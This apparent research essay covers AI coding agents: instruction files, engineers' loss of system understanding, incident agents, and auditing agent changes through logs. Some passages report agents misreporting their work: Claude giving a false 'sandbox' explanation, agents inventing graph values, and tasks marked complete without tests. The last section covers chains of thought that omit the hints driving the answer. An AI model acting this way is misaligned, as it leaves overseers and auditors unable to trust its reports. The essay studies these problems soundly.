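Following most of the advice on how to arrange such files made no detectable difference. Compliance was 60.0% with a file of 25 lines and 64.0% with one of 500, so Anthropic's recommended limit of 200 lines did not matter for this purpose. Moving the rule from the top to the bottom, or adding more files around it, had no clear effect either. Compliance also barely changed when a second file contradicted the rule by forbidding comments of this kind inside functions (64.1% with the contradiction and 63.7% without it). The evidence that length and contradictions made no difference is fairly strong. For position and the number of files, the study can only rule out effects larger than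 about 6 percentage points.

The task mattered far more. Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 71.3% of functions when it built a new analytics page but only 45.1% when it reorganized an existing sidebar. Compliance also fell as a session went on. The odds of compliance, p ÷ (1 − p), fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function. An agent that starts at 80% would have odds of 4, and after ten more functions these would be

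4 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 2.25

or about 69%. The real decline was uneven and differed between tasks, and the study had not set out to look for it.

A meaningless comment is easier to forget than a rule with a purpose, so the exact rates are a poor guide to other instructions. The decline over a session is more worrying for the engineer with the 230-second timeout, because an agent tidying up the settings of twenty clusters might follow her note on the third and overlook it on the eighteenth.

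### Two explanations for the small effects

The coding experiments found at most a small benefit from the files. There are two plausible reasons, and both could apply to the same file. Agents may be able to work out most of what the files contain from the code and other documentation, or the files may lack the knowledge that would help agents most. A company could delete a file that only repeats what agents can infer, but it should extend one that lacks important knowledge.

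Gloaguen and colleagues have the best evidence for inference. They deleted all other documentation from the CTXBENCH projects and reran three of the four pairs, leaving out Claude Code because of the cost. Generated files, which had been useless alongside the other documentation, now raised the success rate by an average of 2.7% and did better than the developers' files.

This result doesn't measure the value of knowledge that was never in the project, such as the hardware fault behind the 230 seconds, because a generated file cannot contain it. Developers could have included such facts in their own files, and the fact that those files worked better than generated ones suggests that they sometimes did. But the surveys of public files found mostly commands, style rules and architecture. The hidden tests would also miss the benefit of leaving a timeout alone, because they check whether the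 new code works, and code with a shorter timeout would work until the next freeze.

A better experiment would use tasks that depend on one local fact, such as the reason for the timeout. Researchers would leave a clue to the fact in half of the projects, perhaps in an old log, and remove every trace of it from the rest. If the null results occurred because agents inferred what the files would have told them, a line stating the fact should help only where the clues are gone. To test whether files lack the important knowledge, the researchers would ask experienced maintainers to write down everything they thought relevant, and compare these notes with the project's ordinary file. If the maintainers could solve the tasks but an agent with their best notes could not, that would be evidence for Naur's view that notes can't convey the knowledge. Khatri lists part of this problem as an open question,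 namely facts that an agent provably cannot infer.

In the closest existing test, *Leveraging Resolved Incident History for LLM-Assisted Software Bug Diagnosis*, Guan, Xu and Rogers (2026) had GPT-5.2 diagnose bugs from 1,172 reports about Dataverse, a system that universities use to store research data. They varied the knowledge supplied with each report, and another model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 1 against the cause that developers had found.

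| Knowledge supplied | Average score for the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| None | 0.238 |
| Passages cut from past bug discussions | 0.325 |
| Past bugs arranged by concepts from the documentation | 0.526 |
| Past bugs as records of symptom, cause and fix | 0.931 |

If the scores are right, a history of failures helps far more than the model's general knowledge of the software, and its form matters a great deal. The passages came from the same discussions as the records, but splitting the discussions into passages separated symptoms from causes. The scores are probably too high, though. The researchers removed each bug's own record before the test, but some discussions had produced several records, and other discussions may have described nearly the same bug. On average, the best match was extremely similar to the new report (0.880, where 1 is a perfect match). Finding last year's answer to the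 same question shows that the archive is useful, but Palcuie wanted more than that from Claude.

### Incidents in late 2026

Palcuie complained that benchmarks for incident agents present a neat problem in a clean prompt, which is nothing like being woken by an incident at 3 a.m. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes benchmarks that use toy projects and simple checks. Its 20 tasks put faults into real open-source applications under a steady load, and also check that the agent's repair is safe. Models have also improved since March, so a late-2026 model might question the capacity explanation without being told.

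*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) compared ways of running agents on 90 faults from eight public datasets. The agent had to name the faulty component from measurements, logs and similar records. Simple setups, which let the model investigate as it likes, were right in 65% to 77% of cases with three mid-priced models. Five published agents that follow procedures written by their designers were right in 16% to 53% with the same models. The best simple setup, Codex, reached 87.0% with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. None of these agents had been given notes about the system's past.

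A written procedure can lead an agent to the wrong diagnosis. In one case, a configuration fault cut off an online shop's inventory service. The service reported no errors because it had stopped receiving requests, while the shopping cart that depended on it reported many. One of the published agents matched the problem to a general procedure that did not include reading the logs, and it concluded that the cart was at fault. Agents that were free to search found a log line showing that the cart's connection to the inventory service had been refused, and they identified that service as the source. Bi and colleagues still recommend giving procedures to the model, but as optional guidance instead of building them into the program that controls it.

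These results support the idea that capable agents can infer a lot, but people had deliberately caused most of the faults, in systems where the evidence was available and the answer was on a list of candidates. Real incidents at a large company are harder. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system that Meta has used in several thousand incidents, mainly in the infrastructure that ranks and recommends content. The system identified the exact cause in 45% of the cases that the researchers could score and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. It found the exact cause most often for hardware and network faults (55%) and least often for failures caused by product experiments (25%).

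Diviner draws on short records that software condenses from past incidents, and on skills and workflows that the engineers who own each service write for diagnosing it. Incidents in which people used Diviner took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation where experts had written material for their own area, and between 0 and 10% less where they had not. This is the strongest sign so far that experts' written knowledge helps agents with real failures. But the comparison is observational, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may have differed in their staff, monitoring or mix of incidents.

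They also ran a controlled test on past incidents, giving plain Claude and Claude inside Diviner the same initial alert. Diviner raised the score for finding the exact cause by 11 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 20), to 30%, and roughly halved the time. But Diviner also adds specialized tools, several agents working in parallel and strict rules about what counts as evidence, so we can't tell from this test how much of the gain came from the experts' skills.

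The researchers' treatment of past incidents bears directly on Palcuie's cache. They studied a group of failures at Meta in which servers that run models suddenly rejected requests and crashed. The symptoms were the same each time, but the causes included faulty upstream services, test traffic, software changes and incompatible requests. The steps and tests of an investigation could be reused in the next incident, but its conclusion could not. Diviner therefore treats a similar past case only as a source of hypotheses, which it must check against current data. After experts had added checks over several rounds, it could find the upstream source in later incidents of this kind within minutes.

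In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), agents often benefited from records of earlier investigations, but unevenly, because a successful investigation of a similar-looking fault may leave out checks that the new fault requires. The CLAUDE.md line about the cache carries the same risk. If requests double because more people are using Claude, an agent that has learned only the correction could waste time investigating a healthy cache.

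An agent without any history has the opposite problem. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) compares current incident agents to an on-call engineer hired for a single incident, because they start from nothing each time. In *Bian Que* (2026), developers removed an agent system's historical knowledge and tested it on 104 operational events. The share it handled correctly at least once in five attempts fell from 94.2% to 86.5%. The model could evidently infer a good deal from the live system without that history.

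Keeping the knowledge current made a larger difference. Bian Que's accuracy fell from about 75% to 32% by the thirteenth day when its developers switched off the process that turns failures into new skills and notes. With the process on, accuracy stayed above 80%. Few systems change that fast, and a training cluster's quirks may last for years, but even a perfect skill helps only temporarily if the expert who wrote it moves to another team.

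At Meta, software proposes changes to Diviner's skills after an incident is reviewed and replays old cases to check for new mistakes. The engineer who owns the skill then decides whether to approve the change. Owners accepted 90% of the proposals that reached them. Skills scored 20% to 40% higher after an update, but Ghosh and colleagues have not yet compared old and new versions on incidents not used in the revision. Until they do, the higher scores could mean only that Diviner has learned the old cases better, as Claude did with the cache.

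## What happens to the staff's own understanding

An engineer at Meta who approves a change to one of Diviner's skills has to know the service well enough to judge the change. Engineers used to pick up this knowledge incidentally as they wrote, reviewed and fixed code. Agents now do much of that work, and in some teams they also write the notes about it.

### How the work taught people

A developer who writes code from scratch, even messy code, has to build at least a partial mental model of it. Storey (2026) points out in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* that a developer can accept the same code from an AI without building that model. A second person used to gain some of this understanding by reviewing the code, and engineers learned from routine failures how a system behaves when it breaks.

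Suppose the engineer at the invented lab had spent the night on the stalled job instead of the agent, and had made the same mistakes. By morning she would have known the reason for the 230 seconds, what a freeze looks like in the measurements, and which error messages mislead. If the agent does the work and writes a good note, she can learn the reason in ten seconds, but she learns little else unless she reads the log.

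She still chooses the agent's task, judges the result and perhaps approves the note, as engineers do at SAP. This work teaches her something too, but it is hard to guess how much.

### Storey's three debts

On 9 February 2026, Storey published a blog post about the loss of this by-product. In a follow-up about a week later, Storey defined cognitive debt as a gap that builds up when a system changes faster than its team's shared understanding of how it works, why it works and how to change it.

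The main example in Storey's first post is a student team building a product quickly in an entrepreneurship course. By week seven or eight, they could not make even simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but when Storey met with them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

This is an anecdote about one team. Storey does not report how much of the code an AI had written, and student projects presumably got stuck like this before AI. The students also had not written down their reasons, so we cannot tell from this case whether better notes would have kept them from getting stuck.

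In March, Storey separated that missing record from the missing understanding, which gave a model with three kinds of debt:

| Debt | Where it lies | What it might be at the invented lab |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Code | Someone has copied the timeout into twenty scripts |
| Cognitive | People | No engineer can predict what a 60-second limit would do |
| Intent | Documents, tests and other records | Nobody has recorded why the lab tolerates the freezes instead of replacing the hardware |

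The model is useful here because an agent's note can quickly reduce intent debt without reducing cognitive debt. Storey expects each debt to make the others worse. If nobody has recorded a system's purpose, newcomers cannot form an accurate picture of the system, and people who lack that understanding cannot record the purpose.

Storey also tells teams to "resist the automation of understanding", because AI-written explanations can make a team appear to understand its system. OpenAI's internal project faces this risk because Codex wrote the design history as well as the code.

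Cognitive debt in this sense belongs to a team, and no single person has to understand everything. Storey suggests looking for signs such as reluctance to change the system, changes with unexpected results, and newcomers who make slow progress despite good documentation. These are reasonable warnings but poor measurements. For example, engineers also hesitate to change a system they understand well and know to be fragile.

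### What researchers have measured

Researchers can test how well one person understands a piece of code, but they have no way to measure how well a whole team understands a whole system, according to *The Substrate Collapse* (Wheeler, 2026). In October, *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026) still listed measures of team understanding as future work. The available numbers therefore come from individuals working on small programs.

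Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, ran an experiment with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java program alone, wrote another with an AI chatbot, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then put four bugs into each program the participant had written and five into the third, and asked the participant to find them. Until then, participants did not know that the study was about understanding.

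| | Written alone | Written with AI | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write the program | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Average time looking for bugs | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Bugs found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Time per bug, adjusted for task and participant | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

Participants understood the code they had produced with AI less well than code they had written themselves, but much better than a stranger's code. Five of them thought mistakes they had made while programming later helped them find the bugs.

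Memory accounted for part of the difference. Participants said they recognized 59.3% of the bugs they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3% in the code written with AI. The test took place in the same session as the coding, and people forget their own code too, so the advantage might shrink within weeks.

The participants were only partly aware of the difference. Before the test, 18 of 33 rated their understanding of the two programs as equal, and 12 rated it lower for the one written with AI. The AI had saved them about ten minutes. One participant described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done", and screen recordings show no clear sign that participants used the saved time for extra checks.

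A common shortcut for measuring a team's knowledge is to look up who wrote each part of the code. Wheeler argues that this record has become useless, since a person can merge an agent's work after studying it closely or without reading it. That goes too far for chatbots, because Oertel and colleagues' participants found bugs about twice as fast in code they had prompted for as in unseen code. It may well be right for agents that submit whole changes by themselves.

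In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files. The other half used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Everyone then answered up to 12 questions about their own program, such as what would happen if a particular line changed. The agent users finished faster and produced more accurate websites, but they scored much lower on the questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations.

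The students then had to extend their websites without the agent, and the two groups did about equally well. The study's analysis suggests that agent users started with better code but understood it less, and that these two effects largely cancelled out. This is good news for a company whose agents write clean code, at least for small extensions.

Careful review seemed to help, but the students who did it still scored below the average of those who wrote their own code. Students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes go through automatically. However, these groups had only seven and six members, and the careful reviewers had known more about web programming beforehand. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI did not require its engineers to review changes, so it gave up a way of learning about the code, though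 a less effective one than writing it.

Most of these participants were students, but experienced developers can also finish a task without understanding it. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten experienced developers use GitHub Copilot on an unfamiliar program. For eight of them, test results matched understanding. Of the other two, one passed most of the tests but could not explain how the solution worked, and the other passed few but explained it well. Ten people are too few to show how common either case is.

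Experiments on learning have had similar results. Oertel and colleagues cite one in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library scored lower on a later quiz than those who learned it without AI.

Unlike all these participants, members of a team that has run a system for a year can fill gaps in each other's understanding by talking, which may be one reason Anthropic's staff spend more time in meetings than before. But if none of them wrote a particular part of the system, they could all have the same gap.

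### Losing practice with failures

Engineers also learn a system by handling its incidents. In *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, Sylvain Kalache (2026) writes that routine incidents let engineers develop a feel for how a system fails while little is at stake, and that AI tools now handle many of them. Kalache predicts that most incidents will get shorter and that complex ones will take much longer, because the engineers who have to step in will be out of practice. Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation".

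Kalache works for Rootly, which sells incident tools, and recommends simulated outages of the kind Rootly has developed with a partner. The comparison with aviation is still fair. Under US rules, airline captains must complete training or a proficiency check every six months, and they practise engine failures that many will never face in flight.

Kalache offers a prediction and no data, and a company could easily misread its own data. Suppose a team has 90 routine incidents a year that take 20 minutes each and 10 hard ones that take four hours. The average is

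(90 × 20 + 10 × 240) ÷ 100 = 42 minutes

If an agent takes over all the routine incidents, the average time for incidents left to people rises to 240 minutes, even though nobody has become worse at the job. To test the prediction, a company would have to decide in advance what counts as a hard incident and compare similar incidents over several years.

Worse, an organization may not notice the problem while it grows. John Allspaw's *Common reverberations of introducing AI* (2026) applies to AI a pattern that the safety researchers David Woods and Sidney Dekker described for earlier technology. A new tool brings new abilities, which raise expectations, but it also brings new complications. Its users invent workarounds to meet the expectations, and from a distance everything seems to run smoothly. Eventually something happens that the workarounds do not cover, and managers who never knew about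 the workarounds blame human error.

In one of Allspaw's scenarios, experienced engineers learn to distrust an incident agent's diagnoses and check them against what they know of the system. Newer engineers never built up that knowledge because they have had the agent since their first day, so they accept its answers. Then the agent leaves an important signal out of a summary, and the company concludes that the engineer should have checked, although it had rewarded speed and never counted checking as work.

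Allspaw invented these scenarios to be plausible, but some of their elements are documented. Until Palcuie added the line about lost caches to CLAUDE.md, Palcuie had to be present to correct Claude, and a colleague who saw only the finished repairs would have had no reason to think Claude was getting anything wrong. Personal instruction files can also hide workarounds, because other engineers do not normally see those files.

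### The case for accepting the loss

The comparison so far has been with engineers who understand their systems, but many teams never had enough of them. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016) estimated how many developers would have to leave before a project was in serious trouble. According to Wheeler, the number was two or fewer in about two-thirds of the 133 popular open-source projects studied. Those developers could resign at any time and take their knowledge with them, but any notes in the repository would remain.

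The estimate infers knowledge from authorship, but it was checked with the projects' main contributors, and human programmers had written the code. It also shows how few people may understand a system. If there are only two, and agents take over the work that taught them, there may be nobody in the next generation who understands it.

Agents can also help people learn. Newcomers who would once have waited for a busy colleague can now ask an agent about any part of the codebase at any hour. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), one developer describes using AI to grasp a project's context quickly instead of spending days on documents and handover sessions. Palcuie's newer colleague, who used Claude to find a fault before Palcuie did, is another example.

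The evidence is mixed, though, on whether engineers who get answers quickly also understand the system better. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) found that Copilot improved developers' performance on an existing program without improving their comprehension. But some of them said they had not used it to explain the code, so the study is a weak test of what a curious newcomer could learn. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code scored 64% on the questions, about the same as those who mostly pasted in the task description, though the six may have asked because they were already confused.

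Prior knowledge probably matters as well. *LACY* (2026) cites a study in which experienced contributors to a project gave expert-level insights 70% of the time when using AI tools, compared with 48% for less experienced contributors. The experienced contributors would probably have done better without AI too, so these figures do not establish *LACY*'s conclusion that the tools help newcomers less than people who already know the code.

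If nobody recorded the reason for the 230 seconds, an agent may invent a convincing one when a newcomer asks, and the newcomer is the person least able to notice. Practitioners complain about such invented explanations in Tavantzis and colleagues' review.

The boldest defence is that the benefits of not understanding a system can outweigh the harm. Vivek Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, objects that the word "debt" makes borrowing sound like a mistake. People take out mortgages to live in a house decades before they could pay for it. A startup that does not yet know whether anyone wants its product is right to write messy code quickly, and Haldar thinks a team can also sensibly put off understanding its system.

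Haldar adds that programmers have always made progress by forgetting. Few inspect the machine instructions that a compiler produces, and nobody could write an application while thinking about the processor, the electronics and the quantum mechanics underneath. A theory of a program has to fit into a human head, so it must leave most things out. Haldar advises programmers to understand the right layer in enough detail for the decision at hand.

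Oertel and colleagues' averages give a rough price for such a loan. AI saved 610 seconds of programming, and the participants then spent 30 seconds longer looking for bugs:

610 ÷ 30 ≈ 20

A developer could return to the code about 20 times before using up the time saved. But participants also missed 20% of the bugs instead of 11.5%, and one missed bug can take up far more than ten minutes. Each program was a single method, and returning to a large system that nobody has looked at for a year could take much longer.

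Haldar concedes that the comparison with compilers is limited. Agents still make mistakes, so people have to supervise them, and people are bad at supervising a machine that is nearly always right. An engineer can safely forget about a layer only while it works as expected, and the timeout on the invented cluster matters because the network sometimes doesn't work as expected.

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes developers who let the agent do the repairs as well. When code they do not understand has a bug, they give the code back to the AI and then run their tests. This works until the agent cannot find the bug, and by then there may be nobody on the team who can take over.

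Sensible borrowers also know how much they owe and expect to repay it themselves. A team cannot yet measure its cognitive debt. At OpenAI, the people outside engineering who submit agents' code save time, while the infrastructure engineers are left with the debt. Haldar's argument is persuasive for prototypes and throwaway code, but much weaker for a training cluster that has to run for years.

### Which remedies anyone has tested

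Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners, and found many suggested remedies. Practitioners recommend keeping changes small enough to review, recording the reasons for decisions, making the author explain a change before merging it, working in pairs, and rotating who looks after each part of the system. Tavantzis and colleagues call for tests of whether these practices work. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports that no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom.

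The best-tested remedy is explaining a change before merging it. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) studied 78 novices building a web application for choosing courses. One group worked without AI, another used it freely, and in the third, the software blocked the AI's code until the participant had explained why it worked. A second model graded each explanation from 1 to 5 and generated guiding questions if the grade was below 3. These participants needed 2.4 attempts on average.

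The researcher then switched off the AI and put a bug into everyone's program. The bug made a course appear to be added but vanish when the user refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to fix it.

| | Quality of the application | Average building time | Repaired the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65.2% | 88 min | 18 of 26 |
| Free use of AI | 92.4% | 48 min | 6 of 26 |
| AI with explanations | 89.1% | 65 min | 16 of 26 |

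Requiring people to explain the code took up about 16 of the 40 minutes that AI had saved, but it raised the share who could repair the code from 23% to 62%. A company would probably accept the extra time for important code.

However, the test favoured the remedy. The software asked participants how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the data behind the page, and the bug was in that handling. Participants may have learned from the question where to look. The benefit could be smaller with a more general question or a bug elsewhere. The participants were also beginners, and they repaired the program immediately after building it.

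An experienced engineer in a hurry could get around the rule by having an agent write the explanation. It is harder to fool a colleague who asks questions in person, but those conversations take two people's time.

Some participants sought explanations of the code without being required to. The six who used AI freely and still repaired the bug had asked it for an average of 4.2 explanations, while those who failed had asked for 0.4. This result fits the hopes for curious newcomers better than Balepur and colleagues' result does, though people who ask for explanations may simply be better programmers. Claude Code has built-in modes that explain its work or leave small pieces of code for the user to write. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), nobody has evaluated whether these modes close the gap in understanding.

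There is less evidence for written reasons. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) compared repositories with and without committed instructions for agents. In the repositories it classes as agent-first, a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 27% with such files and 53% without them. The researchers acknowledge that disciplined teams may be more likely both to write the files and to keep their code simple. They also did not measure what the staff knew about the code.

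*Skills for the future software profession* (2026) suggests that developers could clear cognitive debt later if their company keeps prompts, specifications and logs in a readable form, but Storey writes that recovering the intent behind a decision afterwards is difficult and sometimes impossible. Both could be right about the invented lab. Years later, its staff would find the three-minute freezes in the logs, but not the meeting where somebody decided that new hardware was too expensive.

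According to *Vibe Coding*, Amazon tried a stricter form of review for 90 days, requiring two-person review and formal documentation for changes to about 335 critical systems. This shows that a large company will give up some speed for its most important systems, but there are no figures on what the reviewers learned. Kalache gives no such figures for simulated outages either.

A team could at least start to measure how well its engineers understand their systems. One practitioner in Tavantzis and colleagues' review suggests that every three months a team should pick out AI-written files that change often and check whether two engineers can explain each one. Predictions would be a better test than explanations, because the team can check whether they are right. The lab could ask two engineers what would happen to a job if the timeout were 60 seconds, then try that timeout on a small test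 run during a freeze. Tavantzis and colleagues advise against using such scores to judge individuals, who would then have good reason to hide what they do not know.

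## Auditing a system whose reasons lie in files and logs

When nobody on a team can explain part of its system, an auditor has to look for the explanation in the records. The auditor may be a colleague from another department, a customer's expert or a regulator. For each important change, he needs to know what changed, who or what changed it, who authorized it and what reason they gave. He also has to find out whether that reason is true, which is usually the hardest part.

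A recorded reason can be factually correct without being the reason the agent acted on. The stated reason in the note about the 230-second timeout is that the network freezes for about three minutes. Measurements from the cluster can confirm that, but the agent may have picked 230 for some other reason and added the freezes as a justification afterwards. The difference matters to someone deciding how far to trust the agent's next explanation, though an engineer who only wants to keep the cluster running can ignore it.

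Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, propose a similar list for changes that agents make. A company should be able to identify the agent, the model and the instruction behind a change, and to show that the change works and that nobody has altered the record. It should also know whether the record contains passwords or other sensitive data. The list has no separate question about the reason for a change, perhaps because the instruction often contains the reason, though it does not in the invented case below.

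### Tracing the setting back to an instruction

Suppose the auditor finds the 230-second limit in a launch script two years later, with no comment beside it. He starts with Git, which keeps the history of the lab's code. It shows that the limit rose from 60 to 230 seconds on 14 April, in a commit under an engineer's name that lists an agent as co-author. The commit message reads "Raise timeout to survive network freezes" and mentions a plan file.

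The agent drafted the plan, and the engineer approved it before work began. One step is to raise the timeout above the longest freeze. The plan does not contain the number 230, so she approved raising the timeout without approving that specific value.

The auditor can see in the session log how the agent carried out that step. The agent opened another cluster's launch script, which already had a limit of 230 seconds. It next searched its memory and found a note that jobs on the west cluster freeze for about three minutes and recover. It then wrote that 230 seconds would cover a three-minute freeze with 50 seconds to spare.

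An auditor can trace the memory note to a session in March, when an agent spent a night on a stalled job and measured the freezes. The instruction that prompted the April change is at the top of the April log: "Stop the west jobs dying overnight."

The auditor now knows what changed, that an agent changed it, and that an engineer authorized the goal and the plan. He also knows that the freezes did happen in March. But he can't tell whether the agent worked out 230 from the freezes or copied it from the other script and then found a justification. He also has no record of why the lab put up with the freezes instead of replacing the hardware, because its managers decided that in a meeting.

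### Where the trail can break

This trail is unusually complete, and any of its links could be missing.

| Record | What the auditor learns from it | How he could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | The date, the old value and the account that made the change | Someone moved the code or turned off the credit to the agent |
| Plan | What the engineer approved | Nobody saved it |
| Session log | What the agent read, ran and wrote | Software deleted it after a set time |
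| Memory note | Where the three-minute figure came from | A later agent rewrote it |
| Instruction | What the engineer wanted | It disappeared with the log |
| Model version | What the agent would do in the same situation | The supplier retired it |
| Meeting | Why the lab tolerates the freezes | Nobody took notes |

The commit usually survives, but it may not show whether a person or an agent wrote the code. According to *Tracybot* (2026), few developers explicitly credit AI tools. *Agentic Much?* (2026) notes that users can switch off the marks that agents leave in commits.

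Git can also lose track of a line when someone moves part of a file into a new one. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, found this problem in a 21,000-line tool that Claude had written by itself. Leith published the tool's whole history, including 210 commits and 678 user instructions. A tracing program that searched for each block's old text, and then for the function around it, reduced the share of untraceable blocks from 11.4% to under 2%.

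Teams rarely keep agent plans. In *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) searched 36,710 public repositories and found 85 plan files in ten of them. One repository held 66 of the files, and only seven of the 85 had changed after they were first saved. The search covered only the folders that coding tools use for plans, so it would have missed plans stored elsewhere. Planning modes were also fairly new at the time of the search in May 2026.

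Session logs contain the most detail, but they can disappear without anyone deciding to delete them. Claude Code deletes its transcripts after 30 days by default, and Leith lost some before finding this out. Agents also often return to earlier work after days or weeks. Khan and Kumar K S studied 45 sessions from one developer at Intel and found that when one session used a file from another, the median gap between them was 8.8 days. A tool that linked sessions only if one started within ten minutes of the other's end found 6 of the 24 such pairs. To trace the April change back to the March investigation, the auditor has to follow the files and notes that the two sessions shared.

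However, companies have a good reason to delete logs, which can contain secrets. Khan and Kumar K S found text that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 log records from 16 of the 45 sessions. Their own system protects secrets by recording events without their content. It would show that the agent edited the launch script on 14 April, but it would not keep the engineer's instruction or the agent's explanation, where an auditor would look for the reason.

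### Why files are still an improvement

An auditor who relies on a colleague's memory is usually worse off than one who has files and logs. He can't search her memory, put a date on it or compare it with what she believed last year. If two engineers remember a decision differently, they may never settle who is right. With Git, he can find out in a minute that the limit used to be 60 seconds. *Tracybot* lets a developer click on a line of code to read the conversation with the agent that led to it.

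Transcripts also preserve mistakes that never reached a commit. Of the 105 rounds of coding that Leith could check, 15 introduced a real error that the agent's own tests then caught. Human programmers constantly fix such errors too, usually without anyone else knowing.

An auditor can use logs to catch a false explanation. In Leith's project, Claude told the user that a missing file was in its own "tool sandbox", out of the user's reach. Twelve lines later, Claude ran the same command itself and got the same error. The earlier log showed that every attempt to create the file had failed, so the file had never existed. If an engineer had given this explanation in conversation, nobody could have checked it two years later.

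A company can also make it hard to alter a log unnoticed. Khan and Kumar K S give each record a short code, or hash, that a program calculates from the record and the previous hash:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the record, ‖ means "followed by", and SHA-256 is a standard function whose output changes completely if any part of its input does. Anyone who edits one record therefore breaks the chain from that point on. Five months of the developer's activity took up 15 megabytes, and a laptop checked the whole chain in a third of a second. Someone with full control of the log could still recalculate every hash, so the company should keep a copy of the latest hash where that person can't change it. The chain also can't show whether an explanation was true when it was recorded.

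### When one agent writes all the records

At Anthropic, an engineer would need far more than a working week to read what her agents write in a week, and an auditor has to cover the agents of many engineers. Even in Leith's single project, Claude's replies contained 9,967 separate statements. Leith had two models from competing companies check about 3,900 of them and then reviewed 400 of the verdicts by hand.

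The models judged 94% of simple factual statements accurate, along with about 91% of explanations of how the code worked and 89% of diagnoses of a fault's cause. More than a fifth of the replies contained at least one error. Although these figures come from one project, they suggest that an agent's account of causes is useful but needs checking.

Agents usually describe what they changed quite well. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes) from agents with 6,618 from people. Agents' messages for single commits were closer in meaning to the code than people's (0.72 against 0.68), but their summaries of whole pull requests matched the commits slightly less well (0.86 against 0.88). *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found agents' descriptions generally consistent with their edits. *Analyzing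 Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) raises the concern that agents write these descriptions without human oversight and could mislead people on a large scale. For an auditor, the bigger limitation is that similarity scores measure whether a message fits the change, not whether the reason it gives is true. "Raise timeout to survive network freezes" would score well even if network freezes were not the reason for the change.

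The commit message, the plan, the session log and the memory note all mention the freezes, but their agreement is weaker evidence than he might think. Agents wrote all four, and the first three are based on the note, so they are closer to one statement repeated than to four independent sources.

The same problem affects review. The chance that an error gets through is

P(error survives) = P(writer errs) × P(reviewer misses it, given that the writer erred)

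Suppose the writer gets 10.7% of its diagnoses wrong, as Claude did in Leith's project. If a reviewer misses one error in ten, about 1% of all diagnoses will be undetected errors. If the reviewer is a copy of the same model and misses seven in ten because it is prone to the same mistakes, the share is about 7.5%. These miss rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for most companies' agents.

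*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes how Idaho National Laboratory reviews AI-assisted work on nuclear software. The laboratory's quality rules require an independent human reviewer, and the researchers accept no agent as a substitute. They used Claude Code and Codex to add two test cases to a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive fuel for fusion, moves through materials. In one case, the source paper was ambiguous about the release of tritium as heat repairs radiation damage. The agent left the effect out, so the simulated material retained too much tritium. Automated checks alone did not reveal the error, and finding it took critical human review and extensive testing. In the other case, the agent made up some of the points it was supposed to read from a graph, without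 expressing any doubt.

The laboratory also saves the session logs with the code. Bhave and colleagues found that AI-written summaries of these logs shortened or obscured the record of how the agent made its decisions, so an auditor should have the original log as well as the summary. They recommend a script that saves the log automatically with every commit, because agents stop following instructions to save it in long sessions.

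Good evidence comes from something the agent did not write. For the timeout, this could be measurements from the network equipment or a repair ticket from the hardware supplier. Khan and Kumar K S looked for weaker evidence, which was any test or trial run after an agent's last edit. They estimate that 23.4% of the exchanges in which an agent changed code ended without such a run (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Of the tasks agents marked complete after an edit, 57.8% had no such check between the edit and the mark. The developer may have tested some of this work by hand, which the logs would not show. Unchecked code can also be correct, but an auditor shouldn't accept "completed" as proof that it is.

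### Does the written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Researchers call this text a **chain of thought**, and call it **faithful** if it reflects what actually led to the answer or action. The value of a logged chain of thought as a record of reasons depends on how faithful it is.

The most common test uses a planted hint. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. They select the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer and read its reasoning to see whether it mentions the hint:

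faithfulness = switched answers that mention the hint ÷ all switched answers

According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that when such a hint changed reasoning models' answers, the models often mentioned it in their reasoning less than 20% of the time.

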